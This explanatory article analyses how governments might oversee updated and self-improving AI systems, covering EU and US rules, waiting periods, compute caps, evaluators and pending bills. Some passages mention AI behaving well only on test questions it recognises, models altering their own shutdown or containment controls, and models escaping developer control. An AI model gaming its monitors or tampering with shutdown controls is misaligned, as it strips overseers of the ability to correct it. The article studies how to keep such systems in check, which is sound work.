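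A third example shows how updating one system can affect another. A hospital uses one program to rate patients' surgical risk and another to raise the alarm if they get worse afterwards. A planned update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm program relies on those ratings and may now perform worse, because its maker tested it with the old ones.

In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on where to draw the line. CERRE suggests that the guidelines also cover organisational changes, such as new arrangements for human oversight.

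### Would the EU's rules cover the budget system?

The EU AI Act probably doesn't class an AI system as high-risk if it only advises on the budget. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples of high-risk AI in public benefits, and all of them concern individual people, such as software that decides unemployment claims, flags applications for fraud checks or shares out limited hours of home care. Dutch and Arkansas officials used software for similar tasks, with disastrous results. But the Act generally doesn't treat a program as AI if it only applies rules that people wrote, so it might not have covered the Arkansas algorithm.

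The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page gives an app that recommends a political party to a voter as an example of high-risk AI. None of the page's examples resembles a system that recommends a budget to a minister, although a budget that cuts rural buses could affect thousands of people.

If the ministry instead used the system to decide which pensioners are poor enough for an essential transport benefit, that use would probably be high-risk. The ministry would then take on the supplier's legal duties because it had changed the system's purpose.

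### The Council of Europe and the United States

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members, and binds only parties that ratify it. It covers AI used by public authorities, not just a list of high-risk uses, so it could apply to AI that gives budget advice. It also calls for testing, where appropriate, before first use and after significant modifications. Each country has considerable freedom to decide what that means, and national security is exempt.

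In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in April 2025 on federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact and monitor them, including for changes after deployment. They must stop using systems that don't comply, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in particular cases. A later administration can also replace the guidance without Congress's approval, as happened to the previous administration's guidance.

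State laws use several of the same tools. Spatola cites a Center for Democracy and Technology brief that names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as states with stronger frameworks for public-sector AI. Maryland's 2024 law centres on inventories and impact assessments. The other three states passed their laws in 2025. Kentucky's created a central governance committee, Texas's introduced ethical standards and closer scrutiny for some government systems, and Montana's required human review of certain AI decisions.

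Changes to an AI system affect these tools differently. An inventory can stay accurate even when the model behind an entry changes completely, and an impact assessment goes out of date unless someone is required to repeat it. Human review covers every decision, whichever version of the system is in use, but the reviewer may not know that the version has changed. A central committee could order a new examination if it knew about an update, so it would be useful to require suppliers to announce each one.

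### Approving changes in advance

American regulation of medical software offers a way to allow frequent updates without a new application for each. Since December 2022, federal law has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how the maker will test and introduce them, and their likely benefits and risks. The maker can then release updates that fit the plan.

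A plan for the budget system might let the supplier retrain it on new tax data, as long as its forecasts for ten past years remain at least as accurate as before. The plan would not cover new tools or new goals. This kind of plan suits forecasting much better than advice, because advice has no record of right answers to test against.

Such a plan also assumes that the maker can describe future changes in advance. If an AI system designs its successor, the engineers may be unable to describe what will change. They could still promise that the successor will pass certain tests, but those tests would be the only protection.

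### Which changes would reopen the mandate

Suppose the ministry writes the EU's test for substantial modifications into the budget system's mandate, and the system's first approval allows regular updates and learning.

| Change | Does it require a new mandate? |
|---|---|
| The system may now move money without prior approval | Yes, because this is a new power |
| The ministry uses it to choose who gets a benefit | Yes, because the purpose has changed |
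| The supplier installs a new model version | Probably not, if it is a regular update |
| The agent adds 4,000 notes to its memory | No, if the notes are the kind of learning approved |
| An official lowers the weight on regional fairness in the settings | Unclear, since the software is the same |
| The tax office changes the forecasts that the system uses | Probably not, since the system is the same |
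| The last official able to write a fourth budget option retires | No |

The test works best for new powers and new uses. Most of the changes it would miss come through updates, settings or other parties' data.

The ministry could close most of these gaps by tying the mandate to the system's behaviour. Each month, staff would ask it the same 200 questions about past budgets, using its current notes, settings and incoming forecasts. If its recommended spending for any region moved by more than 2%, the mandate would lapse until someone explained the change. Staff would also have to add new questions, because a system could behave well only on the ones it recognised. Tests like this would not detect the retirement, so the mandate would also need to require a minimum number of staff.

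Officials can still approve a risky change even when it triggers a review. In Santoro's fictional city, they approve an update that lets the management platform set its own intermediate goals because its early results were good. Over time, the platform shifts investment towards neighbourhoods that already perform well.

### Rules that a later government can learn

These rules work best if the government wants to follow them. Peterson uses a formal model, without data, to consider a later government that inherits the rules and wants to get around them.

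AI outputs are uncertain, so an agency that has to defend its decisions adds fixed criteria that either pass each proposal or flag it for closer scrutiny. Peterson calls the boundary between passing and being flagged the "alignment surface", a term unrelated to whether AI pursues its makers' aims. Many government actions are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal, and a leader with authoritarian aims can submit such a measure and revise it until it passes.

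A minister who wants to punish regions that voted for the opposition could ask an AI budget system for one funding formula after another until one passes the fairness check and still cuts money in exactly those regions. A formula based on road length per resident might do this. The minister would no longer need officials, who might refuse to justify cuts like these.

Let ρ be the chance that one draft passes and could seriously weaken democratic checks, and ψ the chance that it then survives long enough to do so. If the leader can try M drafts at each of N decision points, the chance that at least one succeeds is

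1 − (1 − ρψ)^(M × N)

With invented values of 1% for ρ, 50% for ψ, and 20 drafts at each of 10 decision points, the chance is 63%. Allowing only five drafts at each point lowers it to 22%. If faster court action halved ψ, with 20 drafts still allowed, the chance would be 39%.

Peterson then compares this hidden route with open lawbreaking. Standardised checks make lawbreaking easier to detect, but each further step helps less than the one before. Meanwhile, what a leader learns at one decision point becomes more useful at the others. Under a simplified version of the model, the total chance of democratic failure is

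F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × e^(−μ), with μ = μ₀ + ηxs

F₀ is the chance that open lawbreaking succeeds, x is the scale of AI use and s is the degree of standardisation, from 0 to 1. μ measures how exposed the government is to the hidden route, μ₀ is the part of that exposure that exists without standardised AI, and η is smaller when safeguards are stronger. The table uses invented values (F₀ = 0.6 × (1 − s)², μ₀ = 0 and ηx = 0.5) and assumes that such a leader has already taken office.

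| Standardisation (s) | Open lawbreaking succeeds | Hidden route succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 34% | 12% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 22% | 34% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 31% | 34% |
| 1 | 0% | 39% | 39% |

In this example, standardisation helps a great deal at first. Complete standardisation is worse than stopping halfway but still much better than none. With other values, the turning point could come earlier or not at all.

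Budget pressure can push a government past that point because AI spreads faster than courts and agencies can build safeguards. In the model, later democratic governments may undo only part of the expansion because dismantling a working system is expensive.

Peterson acknowledges that clearer rules could also settle disputed cases and leave a leader fewer gaps to exploit. If they did so fast enough, the effect would disappear. A leader who can rewrite the criteria also has no need to search for gaps. The model therefore shows how compliance rules could help a bad government, but someone would have to measure whether they do.

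He proposes separating good records, which help overseers, from fixed criteria that officials can test repeatedly, which help insiders. Reforms often combine the two. A government could keep the records but limit how many drafts an office may submit, and keep the people who test a measure apart from those who carry it out.

The model implies that fresh approvals have a drawback. If a ministry keeps one version for a year, auditors have time to understand it, but a dishonest minister has the same year to learn which decisions pass. Random audits of decisions that have already passed would help, because the minister couldn't prepare for them.

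### What the protection costs

Safeguards can also harm the people they are meant to protect, because waiting for approval delays improvements as well as mistakes. Suppose the invented benefits agency, which decides 10,000 claims a day, gets 2% of them wrong. A new version should lower that to 1.5%, sparing 50 people a day a wrong decision. But there is a 5% chance that the new version gets 10% wrong and nobody notices for 60 days. That would add 48,000 wrong decisions, or 2,400 on average given the 5% chance.

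A review that catches nine out of ten bad versions would prevent about 2,160 wrong decisions on average. A two-week review would cause about 670 wrong decisions by delaying a good version, and a three-month review about 4,300. The review prevents more wrong decisions than it causes only if it takes less than about 45 days. The agency could justify a longer review if the bad version's mistakes were much worse, for example if they caused families to lose their homes.

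A long review is easier to defend for the budget system, because last year's version can still forecast bus passengers reasonably well and a bad pension reform may last for decades. An epidemic or a banking crisis might call for approving a new version within a day. A legislature could limit that approval to 30 days and require its own vote for any extension, so that the ministry could not make it permanent.

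## Limits on self-improving AI

A government can make its ministries wait before they install a new model version, but this doesn't slow the company that builds it. Limits on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, would apply before a new version reaches the ministry. In the invented example, the budget ministry's supplier sends a new version every two months, or 24 over a four-year mandate. If a law added 90 days to each cycle, the ministry would get about ten.

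Chan and colleagues sort the options for governments into visibility (finding out how far companies have automated their research), steering (developing ways to slow or redirect that research), and adaptation (preparing society in case it speeds up anyway). Most of the political argument is about steering, but nobody can enforce a limit without knowing whether a company has broken it.

### Reports and resident evaluators

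Because companies use new models internally first, they could automate much of their research without a regulator noticing. Chan and colleagues argue that existing reporting laws either cover this internal use poorly or don't specify which figures to report. They suggest that companies report what share of research contributions comes from AI, how fast training is becoming more efficient, and how they divide their research spending. Companies would also explain how they decide to give an AI system a larger role in their research.

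California's government has recommended something similar. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for strong limits, describes a plan that would require companies to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. Companies would have two days instead of 15 to report most incidents, and would have to report any loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Quarterly reports make sense if a large training run takes three months, but if a company could produce a new generation of AI every 14 days, it would produce six between reports.

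An evaluator who works inside the company can ask about what a report leaves out. Chan and colleagues compare this arrangement to the work of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and of the federal office that supervises national banks. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The blogger thezvi calls the commitment excellent but thinks developers aren't fully keeping it, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

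It also matters who pays the evaluator. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, recalls that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many risky securities got top ratings. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested products against independent standards. Government evaluators would avoid this conflict of interest, but he expects agencies to struggle to hire enough experts. California would license private evaluators and see their unredacted findings. That would help, though an evaluator the company can replace still has a reason to be lenient.

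### A wait before a new model may help build the next

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for a federal law. The law would require risk assessments, independent tests that could lead the government to block a model, evaluators inside companies, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing. It would also set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. An agency could extend this period.

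*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the proposed wait. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security. Safety research is exempt from the 14-day wait, according to Freedom Bunker, a website that mocks the proposal. That exemption needs careful wording, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it better at research.

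The effect of a wait depends on how long it takes to develop a model. The table assumes that work on each generation can't start until the newest model is allowed to help.

| Wait | A 120-day cycle becomes | A 14-day cycle becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 14 days |
| 14 days | 134 days (12% longer) | 28 days (2 times as long) |
| 60 days | 180 days (50% longer) | 74 days (5.3 times as long) |
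| 90 days | 210 days (75% longer) | 104 days (7.4 times as long) |

A wait therefore does the most when development is fastest, which is why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The table probably overstates the delay at today's pace, because people and older models keep working during the wait. If the previous model does research at 80% of the new one's speed, it does 72 days' worth of the new model's work during a 90-day wait, so a 120-day cycle grows by only 18 days, or 15%. The 14-day wait would add less than three days.

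If development took only 14 days, an older model might finish the successor before the 90-day wait ended, but no model younger than 90 days could have helped. A chain in which each model helps build the next could therefore add at most four models a year, however fast the models worked. With a 14-day wait, it could add up to 26.

A company could weaken the rule by improving its model in small steps. Five successive gains of 4% compound to almost 22%, yet a regulator might not consider any one of them "significantly greater" capability. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each model with the last one that went through a waiting period, not the one just before it.

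### Is it enough?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks Anthropic's promise falls absurdly short. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h when he ought to stop. Häggström supposes that after six more generations Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, and he calls even that number optimistic. Waiting 14 days for each generation would postpone that moment by 84 days.

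By the same calculation, the legal version would postpone it by 360 to 540 days. But a delay is far more valuable than its length suggests if evaluators can find a dangerous flaw in that time and someone must then extend the delay. The agency in Amodei's legal version could extend it, while under the voluntary version Anthropic would decide whether to.

Häggström's deeper objection is that a company on course to destroy the world is morally obliged to stop, whether or not its competitors do. Amodei had already argued that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. As thezvi points out, he doesn't explain how the company would find out that AI was unsafe to build.

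If Anthropic stopped alone, it might not directly gain much time. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival would soon reach the point where Anthropic had stopped. That delay is about as long as the 84 days Häggström derides. Häggström's position therefore depends on a unilateral stop alarming governments and other companies enough to change what they do. A unilateral stop might have that effect, but nobody has tried one.

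Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, also criticises the longer wait. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he said nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Even if the full 90 days counted, a generation that improved twice as much as usual over a cycle 75% longer would still make progress 14% faster than before.

### Capping the computing power

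California's recommendations would also let the state cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to automated AI research, if it judged the risk unacceptable. A cap works differently from a wait. In the simple model of a self-improvement loop described earlier, the speed of research is proportional to the number of chips running AI researchers, so limiting a company to a quarter as many chips would make each doubling of capability take four times as long. With returns to research (r) of 1.5, the first four doublings would take 48, 38, 30 and 24 months, instead of 12, 9.5, 7.6 and 6.

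The loop would still speed up under a cap, because a cap doesn't change r. But a cap slows research from the first day, while a wait has little effect until cycles become short. A regulator could sensibly use both.

A cap on the share of chips a company may use for automated research also becomes less restrictive as the company grows. If a company had to cut that share from 40% to 10%, it could use as many chips for automated research as before once it owned four times as many in total. The state could cap the number of chips instead, but it would then have to decide how many to allow.

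Wiblin warns that companies could relabel their work unless the law defines AI research well. If an agent fixes billing software in the morning and speeds up a training run in the afternoon, someone has to decide which of its hours count as AI research. He also notes that California's incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, praised several parts of the plan but did not mention this cap.

### What counts as self-improvement?

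Lorica thinks the problem of defining self-improvement affects the whole idea of pausing it. He asks whether the term would include a coding agent that improves a training program, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Without a clear answer, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced the Human Control Over AI Act in September. The bill would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity, as Stan reported in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (2026). Khanna said the bill targets AI that trains itself without people, which doesn't exist yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. If the bill defines it that way, the ban would not cover today's research, including work in which AI writes most of the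 code. A company could also avoid the ban by having one employee approve each training run without understanding it.

Another part of Khanna's bill would forbid models from changing their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own. This rule is easier to apply because an inspector can check whether a model altered its shutdown program without first deciding what counts as self-improvement.

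Amodei accepts that self-improvement is a spectrum and offers the waiting period as a way to draw a line on it. Compute caps serve the same purpose. Both limits depend on which model did a task and which chips it used, rather than on what counts as self-improvement. These criteria still need definitions, but they could be checked against a company's records. Lorica considers short delays for safety testing reasonable. He is less convinced by proposals that a model spend three to nine months in public use before it does internal research, because ordinary customers don't give a model access to a laboratory's training systems.

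It is hard to measure whether a system has crossed a capability threshold. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "artificial superintelligence" permanently, but they describe it in two ways. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed people across most domains. Some would argue that current models already meet the first definition, but far fewer would say they meet the second.

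A limit on the pace of progress would need precise measurements as well. If a law forbade any company from advancing at more than twice its old pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic would not show whether the company had complied, because the estimate's interval includes values above and below that limit. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so approving models case by case could amount to "safety-washing", Common Dreams reports. Their objection applies less to waits and caps, which don't require anyone to certify that a model is safe.

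### Who controls the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, criticized Amodei's plan from the opposite side. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

Chan and colleagues take the first danger seriously, and it is a good reason to divide the power. One body could set the standard, independent evaluators could judge whether a company meets it, and a court could review any order to stop. A 90-day wait also leaves officials less room for favouritism than a licence does, because it is the same for every company. Amodei's version loses some of this advantage because an agency can extend the wait, so the law should say what evidence justifies an extension.

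Setting no limits on self-improving AI would also leave power unchecked, because a few executives whom the public can't vote out would keep making the decisions.

High thresholds for regulation can protect small companies. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy framework that Anthropic published in June would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. It would exempt a start-up making videos but still cover a newcomer trying to reach the frontier, which might find the costs harder to afford than Anthropic does.

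Anthropic's draft bill, based on that framework, would also tightly restrain the regulator. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block a model, and could do so only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These limits address much of Le Pogam's fear, but a regulator might be unable to prove that a new model poses such a risk before the harm occurs.

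The draft is also much weaker than Amodei's November outline, and it would override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with many of the essay's proposals, called the draft the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and said the company should be judged by its actions. Amodei has since promised to make passing his five principles a top priority. Whether Anthropic lobbies for one of the stronger bills in Congress will be better evidence of its intentions than either document.

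### Where the proposals stand

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, though FRONTIER's original version would have replaced state laws on frontier safety, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

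Of the three bills, SAFE AI addresses self-improvement most directly. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to maintain set levels of human oversight. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated research. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The other two bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

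The table shows where these and the other proposals stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would require | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators in companies, binding safety standards, possible limits on the pace of progress | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
| MONITOR Act | A licence before a company releases an advanced model | New Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
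| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure and audits of self-improvement, but no binding federal safety standards | Introduced in July; Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised it without her Republican co-author's formal support |
| Human Control Over AI Act | A ban on self-improving models until an agency approves, licences for training and release, auditors in every frontier company | Announced in September on the basis of a summary |
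| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause in advanced AI development until a new agency has set rules | Introduced in September |
| California's recommendations | Quarterly compute reports, a possible cap on automated research, licensed evaluators, emergency shutdown orders | Not law; the legislature returns on 7 December |
| White House Accord | Outside auditors | Voluntary; companies have until 31 December to hire auditors |

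The details of how FRONTIER treats self-improvement come from *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The sponsors of SAFE AI were still asking experts for comments when they published their outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). SAFE AI provides for civil penalties, while the Sanders and Casar bill provides for up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

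Federal bills that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 in the House. If they all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks overcoming a filibuster is probably possible and overriding a veto very hard at the present level of concern.

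Even if SAFE AI passed, it might come too late. Most of it would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If it became law in March 2027, most of it would apply from September 2028. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, six months earlier.

California can avoid the president's veto, but an ordinary law it passes next year wouldn't apply until January 2028. The legislature could make a law effective immediately with a two-thirds majority in both houses. In a special session called by the governor, a simple majority would be enough, and the law would take effect about three months after the session ended. Companies might then challenge it in court, where Wiblin expects them to argue that it restricts free speech, reaches beyond California's borders or allows shutdowns without due process.

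### The case for leaving it to the companies

President Donald Trump has repeatedly rejected binding limits. He argues that AI companies have everything to lose from a disaster and will therefore be "policing each other", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wants limits to be voluntary and says Congress knows less about the technology than the people building it.

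Johnson is probably right about Congress, but legislators don't understand reactor physics either, and they gave reactor regulation to a commission that does. Trump's argument is weaker, because a company can lose at most what it is worth, while a disaster could cost other people far more. Schiff argues that competition makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain, because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

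The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, will test the voluntary approach. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The White House's "SI Force" has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. The deadline makes the commitment firmer than a promise, but a company can meet it by signing a contract. The auditors' access and the response to any dangerous findings will matter more than the date. The administration's practice may also be stricter than its speeches suggest, since Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licences would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases.

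Some people in the industry oppose pacing altogether. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that companies should police themselves without needing anyone's permission or forming a cartel. According to Freedom Bunker, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that Amodei should not be in charge of Anthropic if he thinks the most advanced AI could wipe people out. Sacks may be right that Amodei is inconsistent, but the fact that Amodei profits from advanced AI does not reduce the risk he describes.

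Some also suspect that companies exaggerate self-improvement to look important. Scientific American reports that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote of a "hype train". METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up makes it less likely that the claims are only hype. Self-interest may still have shaped the remedy, since making everyone wait suits a company that fears being overtaken.

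Delay also does harm. If better models would find medical treatments sooner, slowing their development would lead to more deaths. A waiting period limits this harm, because researchers could use each new model to study diseases from the first day, and the wait would delay only later models. A general pause would do more harm of this kind, but would prevent more accidents if the pessimists are right.

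### Rival states and how to check them

None of these laws would bind a Chinese company. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait stretched the American cycle from 120 days to 210 while Chinese companies advanced at the old American pace, a six-month lead would last 14 months and a 12-month lead would last 28. With a 14-day wait, the same leads would last almost five years and more than nine years. This calculation excludes any acceleration, and the leads would last longer if Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models.

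Amodei would protect the lead with export controls on advanced chips, but some chips get past these controls. US officials investigated Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, over suspected smuggling to China, and the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist only in November. Lau and colleagues report that earlier that month the department also moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad.

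Alternatively, both countries could accept the same limits. Khanna wants a treaty that bans self-improving AI and includes monitoring of the leading laboratories. He argues that China has reason to agree because its government doesn't want to lose control of AI either. But each side would need to know that the other was complying, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare verification tools before they reach an agreement.

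Inspectors could start with data centres, since training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Counting chips would help enforce a limit on total computing power, but it would do little to enforce a waiting period, because a busy data centre looks much the same whether a new model is answering customers or designing its successor. To enforce the waiting period, inspectors would need a log showing which model did each job, and the right to rerun some jobs to check the log. If 1% of the jobs broke the rule, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

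This would work only for chips that inspectors know about. A state could run the forbidden research in a hidden data centre, and the smuggling allegations suggest that keeping track of every chip is hard. Smaller amounts of computing power are easier to hide but also achieve less, so verification could be useful even if it missed some. Governments might also refuse to let foreigners inspect data centres that do military work. Software that reveals only whether a job broke the rules could make inspections more acceptable, if both sides trusted it.

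The United States and China are far from agreeing to limit self-improving AI. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, their governments agreed to begin a dialogue on AI risks, and the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents, but the agreement set no limit on self-improvement. Axios reported at the time that the next exchange was due by November. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a hotline for AI emergencies, similar to the Cold War "red phone", according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A hotline can stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other, but it doesn't slow AI research.

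### Preparing for limits that fail

Chan and colleagues' third priority is adaptation, in case AI progress outpaces these measures. They want governments to write emergency plans for events such as a loss of control or a sudden fall in employment, and to rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games. They also recommend building defences that take years to set up, including medical countermeasures against AI-designed diseases.

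Chan and colleagues also recommend that governments use AI in their own policy work so that institutions can respond faster. This could weaken the oversight that the other measures are meant to protect, because a ministry that uses AI to keep up with AI would delegate more just when the systems are changing fastest. Chan and colleagues therefore pair the advice with safeguards. Governments would publish key information about the systems they use and could require those systems to obey the law. Citizens would get timely access to AI that can detect and document unlawful uses of AI by the state.
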